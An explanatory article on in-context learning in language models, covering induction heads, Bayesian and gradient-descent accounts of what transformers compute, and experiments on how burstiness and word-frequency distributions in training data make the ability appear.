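# In-context learning as a trained ability: how pretraining data shapes what a model can learn from its context

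## What is in-context learning, and in what sense is it learned?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained AI model to learn a task from its prompt without any change to the model. The best-known examples come from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The term became common after *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) used it to describe GPT-3, an OpenAI language model.

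If a prompt lists words with made-up labels, such as "otter: zorp", "bread: quil", "heron: zorp", "cheese: quil", and ends with "badger:", a capable language model will continue with "zorp". It cannot have stored that answer beforehand, because no text pairs animals with "zorp". If the two labels in the prompt were swapped, the model would continue with "quil". *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports experiments of this kind on three open models of three to four billion parameters, with twelve labelled demonstrations in each prompt and labels such as foo/bar and zorp/quil.

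A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training sets. Reading the prompt about otters and bread changes none of them. The model uses the same weights when it answers "zorp" to one version of the list and "quil" to the other, and in a fresh conversation that contains only "badger:" the invented label is gone. The two runs differ in their activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. Commercial models work the same way. A company freezes a frontier model's weights when it deploys the model, and praising the model in a chat doesn't change them, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online publication Transformer. Even when ChatGPT recalls a user's name from an earlier chat, it is looking the name up in its context, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out in *When AI Systems Learn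 During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*.

### How a transformer reads a prompt

Developers train language models mainly by next-token prediction. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is a number that is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, over an enormous body of text. Because the model is trained to predict the next token, a task in a prompt has to take the form of text to continue.

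Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention matters most for in-context learning. An attention head compares the vector at one position with the vectors before it and copies in information from those that match. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, note that the match can rest on position ("the token just before this one") or on content ("earlier tokens like this one"). Small networks called multilayer perceptrons then process the copied information. Each head and perceptron adds its output to the vector at that position, so later layers can use what earlier layers retrieved. This lets a fixed network compute different things for different prompts.

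### Learning in the weights and learning in the context

Neural networks ordinarily learn through in-weights learning, in which gradient descent slowly stores information in the weights over many examples. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with in-context learning, which is fast and involves no gradient steps. The opening example requires both, because the model must know from its weights that a badger is an animal and learn from the prompt that animals are "zorp".

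The two sources can also conflict. When *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* used the real words "animal" and "food" as labels, about 2.7 to 2.9 nats (a logarithmic unit of probability) of the models' preference for the right answer came from retrieval in the context, and 2.2 to 2.7 came from what the words already meant. Swapping the two words, so that the prompt labels animals "food", makes these contributions oppose each other and nearly cancel.

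Researchers had built in-context learners on purpose well before GPT-3. Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016), in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, trained a network with an external memory on short episodes. In each episode the network saw images of handwritten characters from five classes, one at a time, guessed a label for each, and received the correct label along with the next image. They reshuffled the labels for every episode. A character with label 3 in one episode might have label 1 in the next, so storing the pairing in the weights did not help, and the network had to hold it in memory during the episode.

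Santoro and colleagues looked for the weights θ that minimise the expected value of L(D; θ), where each D is a whole small dataset drawn from a distribution p(D). Ordinary training minimises the loss on a single dataset. Here the loss adds up the network's mistakes while it is learning each new D, so gradient descent favours weights that make it learn quickly.

After 100,000 such episodes, the researchers stopped updating the weights and tested the network on characters that had not appeared in training. It labelled 36.4% correctly on the first appearance of a class, 82.8% on the second and 98.1% on the tenth. The first figure is above the 20% expected from guessing because the network could rule out labels it had already matched to other characters. Human participants labelled 57.3% correctly on the second appearance and 92.4% on the tenth. A plain feedforward network, which has no memory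 to carry a pairing from one image to the next, stayed near 20% throughout.

This deliberate kind of training is called meta-training, and GPT-3 had none of it. OpenAI trained a transformer with 175 billion weights to predict ordinary text, in which nobody reshuffles the meanings of words between documents. Yet its performance improved when the prompt contained examples. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, it scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues also gave it definitions of made-up words. Given a definition of "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument, it wrote a sensible sentence about playing one at home. They had conjectured that this ability would grow with the size of the model, so it was not a complete surprise. But neither the architecture nor the training objective was designed to produce it, which is why Chan and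 colleagues call it emergent.

The ability was also far from automatic. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) connected images to a language model whose weights were kept fixed, and used nonsense names such as "dax" and "blicket" for categories of picture. The system could not attach five new names to five categories at once.

### The slow loop and the fast loop

Brown and colleagues described GPT-3's ability as a form of meta-learning, in which a slow training process produces a fast learner. The slow process, or outer loop, is gradient descent, which runs over a vast number of sequences and changes the weights. The inner loop runs inside a single prompt and changes only activations. Brown and colleagues introduced the term "in-context learning" for this inner loop.

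This picture predates large language models. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) applied it to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. They used a slow, general-purpose learning algorithm to train a recurrent network, which carries a running state from step to step. The trained weights encoded a second, faster algorithm, and the activations held that algorithm's progress on the current problem. The two algorithms need not resemble each other. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta and colleagues (2019) stress that the faster algorithm keeps learning after the weights are frozen, and they cite earlier networks in which it had learned to adjust its own learning rate.

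Russin and colleagues (2024) observe in *From Frege to chatGPT* that a problem can be new to the inner loop and familiar to the outer one, which makes the word "new" ambiguous. In the list of otters and cheeses, the pairing of animals with "zorp" exists nowhere outside the prompt, but the form of the list, a series of items each followed by a colon and a label, is common in the text on which language models train. The model plainly got the pairing from the prompt, so the dispute is about how it got the ability to use such a list at all.

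### A mechanism: the induction head

Researchers know in some detail how one simple kind of in-context learning works. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studies attention heads that predict B after a sequence of the form A B … A. For example, given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head raises the probability of "sat".

Predicting B after the second A in a sequence like "A B … A" takes two attention heads in different layers. At the position of B, a head in the earlier layer attends to the previous token and copies A's identity into B's vector, as a record that A came just before. When A occurs again, the second head, the induction head proper, attends to the earlier vector that records A as its predecessor and copies B forward as the prediction. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context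 Learning* that a single layer could not do this, because B and the second A initially have no information in common for a head to match on.

The rule works for any A and B, so an induction head is not a stored table of word pairs. Olsson and colleagues identify such heads by testing them on repeated strings of random tokens. Literal matching would fail on "badger", which occurs only once in the opening prompt. For such cases, Olsson and colleagues propose a looser version in which the head attends to an earlier item similar to the current one (an otter, a heron) and predicts something similar to what followed it.

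Ordinary attention heads turn into induction heads during training, without an engineer building them in. Muşat and colleagues proved that in a simplified two-layer transformer, under idealised conditions, training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions. In their experiments, only three of these grew large, corresponding to the three steps above: attending from the label to the item before it, attending from the query to the right label, and outputting that label. The time until the induction head appears grows with the square of the context length.

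Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form early, in the same short window in which the models become much better at using their context. In small attention-only models, they showed by disabling them that the heads contribute causally to in-context learning, but their evidence for large models was correlational. More recent experiments provide some causal evidence for larger models. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter Llama model recalling a list moved on to the correct next item with probability 0.98. Disabling 50 induction heads reduced this to 0.28, while disabling 50 random heads reduced it only to 0.90.

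Recalling a list is close to literal copying, though, and another kind of head seems to matter more on tasks that a model has to infer from examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the whole task, such as "give the opposite". *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division in newer models, where disabling function-vector heads does more damage to few-shot tasks and disabling induction heads does more damage to the prediction of tokens late in a text. Induction heads are probably the clearest known example of a trained mechanism for learning from context, but only a partial explanation of what large models do.

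### Few-shot examples as one part of a spectrum

That last comparison uses two different measures. Brown and colleagues assessed GPT-3 by its accuracy on a task after a few examples. Olsson and colleagues measured the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which reflects every way earlier text helps to predict later text.

In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) base their definition on the wider idea. They compare the best possible predictor given everything so far in a sequence with the best possible predictor given only the current item and its position. If the first has a lower expected loss, they propose, training on such sequences will produce some form of in-context learning. The resulting spectrum starts with simple tasks such as repeating a piece of information after a delay. Grammar comes a little further along.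 In "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", the plural "feed" depends on "Boys", several words back. The spectrum also includes working out what a pronoun refers to, following an instruction, playing a role and extending a series of numbers. Learning from labelled examples is a fairly narrow part of it, in which the context consists of parallel pairs and the model has to find the relation they share.

Lampinen and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection that a definition this broad makes the word "learning" meaningless. They reply that a model that reads a truly novel definition and then uses it to answer questions has learned something, which few would dispute, and that linking a pronoun to an unfamiliar character differs from this only in degree. The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on how far the model's ability generalises, since a model might resolve pronouns well and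 be unable to learn anything more interesting from its context. Papers still use the term differently. *When Context Sticks* (2026) follows the narrow definition, learning tasks from a few demonstrations, while *Nested Learning* (2025) applies the term to any model that adapts to a given context.

Most controlled experiments use only labelled examples, because researchers can then list every task in the training data and test the model on one that was left out.

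### Three kinds of novelty

A task here is one rule linking inputs to outputs, and a task family is a set of rules of the same form. In a standard experiment, the family is the linear functions, y = w · x, and each task is one particular vector w. Each prompt contains several pairs of x and y, and the model has to predict y for another x.

The mildest kind of novelty is a new input for a known task, where training included the vector w but not the numbers x. A model could succeed by identifying which of its training tasks the prompt shows. A new task in a familiar family uses a w that never occurred in training, although other linear functions did. Picking the nearest stored task will then generally give a wrong answer. A new family is a form of rule that training did not contain, such as a sine curve for a model trained only on straight lines.

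Published work labels these differently. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates intra-task, intra-problem and inter-problem generalisation, but it uses "task" to mean a whole class of functions, such as all multiples of sin(x). Its intra-task generalisation therefore includes new tasks in a familiar family. The other two levels concern combinations of these classes, such as sums of two sine functions. Intra-problem generalisation means handling new combinations after training on a few others, and inter-problem generalisation means handling them after training on none.

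The middle kind varies in degree. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained models on linear functions whose vectors all pointed within a certain angle of one fixed direction, then tested them on vectors pointing elsewhere. Every test task still belonged to the familiar family of linear functions, but some were far from any task in training.

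### Three claims in one question

Is what a model can learn from its context a disposition, does training produce that disposition, and does training limit it? These are separate questions, and evidence on one may leave the others open.

The first is that the ability comes from training. In a weak sense this is trivial, because a transformer with random weights does nothing useful with a prompt. The claim is informative only if we can identify which feature of the training produces the ability and show that otherwise similar models trained without that feature lack the ability.

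The second claim is that the form of the ability depends on the data. Gibson and colleagues illustrate this with Markov chains, random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. A network trained on a fixed set of chains can use the context to identify the current chain and then retrieve that chain's probabilities from its weights, or it can estimate the probabilities directly from the context. Both methods count as in-context learning and can predict well on the training chains, but only the second works on a chain outside the set.

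The third claim is that the training data also limit what a model can learn from context. This does not follow from the other two claims, because training on a finite collection of tasks might produce a procedure that works far beyond those tasks, much as an induction head's copying rule applies to tokens that never occurred together in training. How far such procedures generalize is an empirical question, and the answer affects how much a model with frozen weights could still learn to do after its release.

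## Why does training to predict sequences produce a learner?

Every document has an author, a language and a subject, which affect all of its words even if the text never names them. A model that infers these from the opening paragraph will predict the later paragraphs better, which lowers its loss. Most explanations of in-context learning start from some version of this argument, in which the unstated fact that the model infers is the task behind the sequence.

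### The lowest loss requires inference

A model's loss on a sequence is the sum of its losses at each position. Take one position, and call everything before it the context c. The model gives each possible next item x a probability p(x | c). If q(x | c) is the true probability of x after c in the training data, the average loss at that position is

−Σₓ q(x | c) log p(x | c)

This sum is smallest only when p equals q. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) applies this result to whole sequences. A model reaches the lowest possible loss only if it gives the true probabilities at every position.

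Now let a hidden task T generate each sequence, and let P(T) be the share of training sequences that come from T. The true probabilities are then

q(x | c) = Σ_T P(x | c, T) · P(T | c), where P(T | c) is proportional to P(c | T) · P(T)

P(T) is the prior, the probability of a task before any examples. Bayes' rule, the second half of the formula, multiplies the prior by how well the task explains the context to give the posterior, P(T | c). The best prediction is an average of what each task would predict, weighted by the posterior. As the context grows, tasks that fit it badly get less weight and the prediction improves. A network may work quite differently internally, but its outputs must match this average for its loss to be as low as possible.

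### Two urns

Suppose the training data comes from only two urns, one with 80% red balls and 20% blue, the other with 20% red and 80% blue. A coin toss picks an urn for each training sequence, and the sequence records draws from that urn, with each ball put back before the next draw. Before the first draw, the best prediction is a 0.5 probability of red.

The mostly red urn produces a particular sequence of 4 reds and 1 blue with probability 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.0819, compared with 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0013 for the mostly blue urn. The ratio is 64 to 1, so after these five draws the posterior probability of the mostly red urn is 64/65, or 0.985. The probability that the next draw is red is then 0.985 × 0.8 + 0.015 × 0.2 = 0.79.

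This calculation is the specialised predictor, which weighs only the training tasks. Papers also call it memorising. The general predictor weighs every task in the family, which here means urns with any share of red. If all shares are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule reduces to the add-one rule, (reds + 1) / (draws + 2). After 4 reds in 5 draws, it gives 5/7, or about 0.71.

| Urn | Draws so far | Specialised predictor | General predictor |
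|---|---|---|---|
| 80% red (in training) | 4 reds in 5 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 80% red (in training) | 80 reds in 100 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 60% red (new) | 60 reds in 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The specialised predictor learns faster on the training urns. Its uncertainty about which of the two urns is in use adds at most log 2 (0.69 nats) to its total loss, however long the sequence. The add-one rule adds about 1.8 nats over the first hundred draws from the 80% urn, and this excess keeps growing slowly. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a bound of the same form, in which the error for a mixture of N components is at most log N divided by the length of the context.

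With a new urn that is 60% red, the advantage reverses. After 60 reds in 100 draws there are 20 more reds than blues, and each surplus red multiplies the odds for the mostly red urn by 4, which brings them to about a trillion to one. The specialised predictor therefore settles on 0.80 and never learns the true proportion of 0.60. Its average loss is then 0.78 nats per draw, worse than the 0.69 from ignoring the context and always answering 0.5.

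The general predictor also has a prior, but a wider one. It ignores the order of the draws, so it would keep predicting about 0.5 even if red and blue strictly alternated. It can learn any new task within the family it was trained on, but it doesn't help with tasks from a new family.

A network trained on the two urns does not necessarily become the specialised predictor, even though that predictor has the lowest loss, because training rarely tests how the predictors differ on unusual contexts. Only about one in a million training sequences of 100 draws would contain exactly 60 reds, so a network's answer there has almost no effect on its training loss. Which predictor a real network comes to resemble depends on the number of training tasks and the length of training, among other things.

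### How much follows from a low loss

Riechers and colleagues call in-context learning a "mathematically inevitable consequence" of predicting the next token well. How much to expect depends on the data. If every training sequence came from the same biased coin, earlier tosses would carry no information about later ones, and a model would have nothing to learn from its context. If the only rule is that a 1 never follows a 1, looking back one token is enough. Learning over a long context improves prediction when the statistics of a single sequence differ from those of the data as a whole, as they do with the urns.

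Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of tosses from N coins, with biases spaced evenly between 0 and 1. During training, the loss at each position approached the curve they had calculated in advance. With many coins, the avoidable part of the loss, averaged over the coins, falls roughly as 1/(2n) after n tosses, so doubling the context halves it.

For a fair coin, the loss at first rises with more context, because the first heads or tails make a biased coin look more likely. It falls only after further tosses. How quickly a model learns one task therefore depends on which other tasks it trained on.

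The same reasoning explains why an induction head is useful. In a toy corpus, half the sequences were about Mr. Dursley and half were about Mr. Wonka, with filler words between mentions. Either name could follow the first "Mr." in a sequence, but after that a model can predict the name by copying the earlier one. During training on this corpus, the model's loss showed the bump that Olsson and colleagues had linked to the formation of induction heads.

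The argument isn't specific to language or transformers, and Riechers and colleagues expect the same effect in models of images, sound or touch. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) reports the effect in models trained on genomic sequences.

But "inevitable" is too strong without some conditions. The conclusion applies to models whose loss is close to the minimum, and whether gradient descent gets a network there is a separate question. It also uses the broad sense of in-context learning, in which any benefit from earlier tokens counts. Riechers and colleagues state that it covers only contexts drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Few-shot prompts usually fall outside that distribution.

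### Prompts unlike the training documents

A prompt might state that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then break off after "Marie Curie was". Ordinary biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked whether a model that had fitted ordinary documents perfectly could still infer the task from such a prompt.

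In their theory, each document has a hidden concept, for example "biography". The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token from each. A biography might move from name to nationality to occupation. A prompt consists of short, independent examples that share one concept, with a delimiter such as a line break between them. The tokens inside each example are evidence for the shared concept. The transitions from one example to the next are improbable under the training distribution and can mislead the inference of that concept.

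Xie and colleagues proved that the predictor's accuracy approaches the best possible as examples accumulate, provided a condition they call distinguishability holds. For every rival concept, the divergence between its predictions and those of the right concept, summed over the tokens of one example, must exceed an error term for the start of the example and the delimiter. The rival's weight then shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join, and both the inputs and the labels count as evidence.

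The proof assumes that the prompt's concept belongs to the family of concepts the model was trained on. To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, totaling about ten million tokens, from five concepts. Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, both became more accurate as prompts contained more and longer examples. Transformers trained on a single concept or on random transitions gained nothing from examples, although the random transitions included every possible pair of adjacent tokens. In-context learning also failed on prompts from five concepts outside the training set.

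That last failure resembles the specialised predictor's failure on the 60% urn. But it is weak evidence of a general limit, because training a network on only five concepts does little to make it develop a method for inferring a sixth.

The experiment also shows that the training loss only loosely constrains behaviour on prompts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples in the prompt, a 12-layer transformer reached 81.2% accuracy and an LSTM reached 95.8%, even though the LSTM was slightly worse at predicting held-out documents, with a loss of 1.35 against 1.33. Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM benefits from its similarity to a hidden Markov model. The argument from low loss does not establish how a model extends what it has learned to unfamiliar contexts. If their suggestion is right, this depends partly on the architecture.

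The Gradient's overview article *In-Context Learning, In Context* reports two objections to the theory. Gabriel Poesia notes that a Bayesian predictor makes the fewest possible errors, but that a model with equally few errors need not behave like one. It could pick the right label every time and still have the probabilities wrong. Training on next-token loss partly answers this objection, because only the true probabilities minimise that loss, but this applies only to contexts that occur in training. Ferenc Huszár objects that the theory makes very strong assumptions about how the prompt relates to the training distribution, and that its task is closer to completing a sequence than to classification. Later work has tried to move past toy data. For example, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) sets out a Bayesian account for large language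 models in practical settings.

### What does the network compute?

Bayes' rule specifies the best output but not how a network computes it. Researchers have studied that computation mostly with linear regression, where the best output has a short formula.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on linear functions, using a new random vector w of 20 numbers for each prompt (*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*). The model's normalised squared error was 0.02 with 20 examples, just enough to determine w, and 0.0006 with 40. Its accuracy was close to that of least squares, the standard and optimal method for this problem.

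Stored answers could not explain this, because even the best match among the 32 million vectors used in training would have given an error of about 0.2. With only 10,000 training vectors, the model did about as well as it did with 32 million. It also handled noisy examples and queries from a region of space that the examples did not cover reasonably well, though neither had occurred in training.

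What the model learns to do depends on the functions it trains on. When Garg and colleagues used vectors with only three non-zero entries, the trained model learned to use this sparsity and needed fewer examples than least squares. It roughly matched Lasso, a method designed for such cases. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that least squares is also formally an in-context learner, since it takes examples and returns predictions, but that a transformer's algorithm comes from training.

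Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared trained transformers with the Bayesian answer directly. For squared error, the best prediction is the posterior mean, the average of the possible answers weighted by their posterior probability. Let the entries of w come from a bell curve around zero with variance s², and let the labels contain noise with variance σ². The general predictor is then ridge regression, which estimates

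ŵ = (XᵀX + (σ²/s²) I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X holds the example inputs, y their labels, and I is the identity matrix. The added term pulls the estimate towards zero, more strongly when the labels are noisy. If training instead contains only M equally common vectors w₁ to w_M, the same reasoning gives the specialised predictor, which papers on regression call dMMSE:

ŵ = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−‖y − Xwᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−‖y − Xwᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

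This is a weighted average of the stored vectors, with the most weight on those that best fit the examples. It cannot leave the region that the stored vectors span.

Akyürek and colleagues drew a new w for every prompt, so they expected ridge regression. Each time they varied s² and σ², ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal ratio described the transformer best. On problems without noise, a one-layer model was closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. The Bayesian answer therefore describes networks with enough capacity to compute it, while weaker networks approximate it in other ways.

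Akyürek and colleagues also trained small auxiliary networks to read quantities out of the transformer's activations. They could recover Xᵀy, an intermediate step in the formula, from around layer 7, and the estimate of w from around layer 12. This order fits a step-by-step calculation. But the transformer doesn't necessarily use every quantity that can be read from its activations, and the researchers describe these results as preliminary.

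### Gradient descent inside the network

A more specific proposal holds that the layers of a transformer carry out gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Take a linear model whose weights start at zero. One gradient step on the squared error over N examples, with step size η, leads to this prediction for a new input x:

(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention head can compute this sum in one pass. It takes the dot product xᵢ · x of the input x with each earlier xᵢ, then adds up the labels yᵢ, each weighted in proportion to its dot product. Suppose the examples are (1, 0) with label 2 and (0, 1) with label −1, and η/N is 1. For the input (1, 1), the head returns 2 − 1 = 1, which is the correct label when w = (2, −1). Most problems take more than one step, and a deeper network can perform one step per layer.

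*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives the construction. It uses linear attention, which omits softmax, the operation that normally turns the matches into positive weights that add up to one. The construction shows only that a transformer with particular weights can run the algorithm. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) stresses that training might never find those weights.

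Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on regression prompts and compared it with their construction. The predictions matched almost perfectly, as did the weights after a correction for scale. A layer with the average of the trained and constructed weights had the same loss as either. On inputs larger than those in training, the trained layer's predictions worsened along with those of gradient descent. This is unusually direct evidence about a mechanism because the comparison includes weights as well as outputs.

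The match with gradient descent is looser for more realistic networks. Trained five-layer models beat five steps of ordinary gradient descent. They agreed with a modified version that transforms the inputs at each layer to speed up convergence. But averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss. Restoring softmax weakened the agreement further, although *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes a related form of gradient descent for classification with softmax attention. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

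The gradient-descent and Bayesian accounts are compatible. Bayes' rule describes the output that training favours, and gradient descent is one procedure that could produce it. For example, repeated gradient steps from zero converge on the least-squares solution, which is also the Bayesian answer when there is no noise.

### Choosing among algorithms

Bai, Chen and colleagues proved in *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) that a single transformer can contain several learning algorithms and pick one to suit the prompt. It can fit each algorithm to some of the examples, check the fits on the rest and use the one with the smallest error. Or it can test the data, for example by checking whether the labels are categories or continuous numbers, and then apply the appropriate method.

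Bai and colleagues trained one transformer on regression prompts with two levels of noise, 0.1 and 0.5. Each level requires a different ridge formula, and the prompts didn't state which level applied. The model came close to the best possible error on both levels, whereas models trained on one level did poorly on the other. This looks like selection between the two formulas, but the Bayesian formula also predicts it if the noise level is another hidden part of the task.

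Wu, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Why In-Context Learning Models Are Good Few-Shot Learners?*, doubt that trained models select an algorithm. They trained a transformer on a mixture of three types of classification problem, each with a known best algorithm, and tested it on a fourth, in which the label depends on a point's distance from the origin. None of the three algorithms can do better than guessing on the fourth type, but the transformer became more accurate with more examples, while remaining well short of perfect. On the three familiar types, its accuracy fell as the inputs moved away from the training distribution, which should not happen if it had simply picked the right algorithm. Wu and colleagues conclude that the transformer had fitted its own learning procedure to the training data, one that is more flexible than the standard algorithms but less reliable.

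### Do language models work this way?

Most of the regression networks above were trained only on example pairs, so they are closer to the deliberately meta-trained networks of 2016 than to GPT-3. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that such results show that some transformer can perform gradient descent on its context, but are no evidence that a model trained on ordinary text does so.

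Part of their case is that von Oswald's construction, at the size of the language model LLaMA-7B, would make over 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices zero, while the real matrices are far denser. This argument is weaker than it looks, because von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices have to match, and many denser matrices have the same product. Stronger evidence comes from the language model GPT-J, whose in-context accuracy on a news-classification task stayed about the same over a stretch of training in which the weights kept changing, so the ability can't depend on one exact setting of the weights.

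Shen and colleagues also compared how LLaMA-7B behaved when given up to eight examples of a task in its prompt and when fine-tuned on the same examples by gradient descent. In each case, they looked at the ten tokens the model rated most likely. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the examples in different orders. The difference remained when they fine-tuned only those weights that might contain an inner model under the theory. The test was inconclusive because nobody knows which weights would make up such an inner model, and they could not search through all the candidates. They also concede that the claim they tested, an equivalence for every pretrained model and every task, may be stronger than necessary.

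Their most general argument is that gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, while a language model's output depends on the order of the examples in its prompt. LLaMA-7B was also more sensitive to order than variants of gradient descent that process examples one at a time. The same objection applies to the simplest Bayesian account, because only the counts matter in the urn example. It is weaker against Xie and colleagues' version, in which a model trained on connected documents does not treat the examples in a prompt as independent. The accuracy of their own four-layer transformer differed by 10 to 40% between arrangements of the same four examples.

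## Which properties of the training data make in-context learning appear?

Ordinary text contains few lists of worked examples, so something else in it must lead a model to learn from its context. Chan and colleagues suspected three features that language shares with other natural data. First, words are bursty, meaning they tend to recur in clusters. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives the example of the word "burstiness", which appears several times in that paper and never in most other texts. Second, word frequencies are very uneven, with a few common words and many rare ones. Third, a word can have several meanings or share a meaning with other words.

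To find out which of these matter, the researchers built them one at a time into data that otherwise resembled ordinary supervised learning.

### A task that memory or context can solve

The data came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. A training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a query image whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could get every answer right by memorising each character's label. The fixed labels are the main difference from the 2016 experiment of Santoro and colleagues, in which labels changed with every episode.

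In a bursty sequence, the query's character also appeared three times among the eight images, so the model could look up the label there instead. Another character appeared three times too, so repeating the most frequent label would not work. Non-bursty sequences consisted of characters drawn at random from 1,600, so the query's character had only about a 0.5% chance of being among the eight.

Since memory and context give the same answer in training, Chan and colleagues used separate tests to tell them apart:

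- **In-context learning.** The context showed two characters that were absent from training, with four images of each. The researchers labelled one 0 and the other 1, at random for each sequence, and compared only the model's outputs for those two labels, so guessing would score 1/2. The model had already learned 0 and 1 as the labels of other characters, which if anything made the test harder.
- **In-weights learning.** The characters had their training labels, but the query's character did not appear in the context. The model had to pick from all the labels it knew, and guessing would usually score 1/1,600.

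### What changed when the data changed

A 12-layer transformer became better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning as the share of bursty sequences in its training data rose. In some runs, the model relied on context early in training but later relied on information stored in its weights.

The researchers then kept 90% of sequences bursty and raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. In-context learning improved and in-weights learning declined. Having fewer exposures to each character only partly explains the decline, because the model with 1,600 characters had memorised far less even after the same number of exposures per character. Rotating and mirroring the images produced 12,800 classes and strengthened the effect again, but it also made the dataset more ambiguous, because a symmetrical character looks the same in a mirror but now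 had a second label.

Another experiment tested the effect of ambiguity by giving each character several possible labels. For each sequence, the researchers picked one of a character's labels at random and used it throughout. A model can memorize the possible labels, but it needs the context to tell which one applies. In-context learning increased with the number of labels per character. Words are often ambiguous in a similar way. For example, a document about rivers will probably use "bank" in one sense throughout.

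The last manipulation varied how much the images of each character differed, from a single fixed image to drawings by all 20 people. More variation led to more in-context learning, which surprised the researchers because variation makes a character harder to recognise. Apparently it hampers memorising even more than it hampers comparison with the images in the context.

Burstiness and a large number of classes were both necessary for in-context learning. Models that had the ability could use it on unfamiliar characters almost as well as on familiar ones with new labels. Except in the experiment with several labels per character, training had contained only one assignment of labels to characters, yet the models learned to follow others.

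Later work has made the idea of burstiness more precise. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) separates the probability that an item A recurs after an earlier "A B" from the probability that B then follows it again. The second probability was 1 in the Omniglot sequences, where a repeated character always had the same label, but it is lower in natural text. *Contrast Matters* (2026) uses real language tasks and replaces exact repetition with degrees of similarity. It finds that a context also needs contrasting examples, because without them a model may learn to copy whatever label it sees. The second repeated character in the Omniglot sequences guarded against a similar shortcut.

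### Common and rare items together

All these experiments strengthened one kind of learning but weakened the other, yet large language models have both. Chan and colleagues suspected that the difference lay in word frequencies. They made the frequency of the character ranked x proportional to 1/x^α, a Zipfian distribution. The earlier experiments had used α = 0, where all characters are equally common, and a higher α concentrates the data on a few of them. With 12,800 classes, the ten most common make up about 29% of draws at α = 1 and about 94% at α = 2.

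At α = 0, the model learned from context but did not memorise. At high values, it memorised the common characters but lost in-context learning. At α = 1, it did both well. It did not memorise the rare characters at any exponent. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, which fits the idea that common words teach a model to memorise and the many rare words teach it to learn from context. But the researchers treat the match as a coincidence and note that the best exponent may differ in other training set-ups.

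The two abilities also coexist less completely than the main test suggests, because the α = 1 model did not always use the appropriate one. When it could answer with any label, instead of only the two in the context, it often gave a label that was not in the context. Its in-context accuracy was then relatively low, though still clearly above chance.

### Why the recurrent networks failed

Chan and colleagues also replaced the transformer with two kinds of recurrent network, a simple one and an LSTM, each with 2 or 12 layers. They trained each version 15 times with different learning rates and warm-up periods. None of the 60 runs on data with 1,600 characters and 90% bursty sequences did better than chance at in-context learning. The recurrent networks were also no better than transformers at memorising, so a bias towards memorising cannot explain the result.

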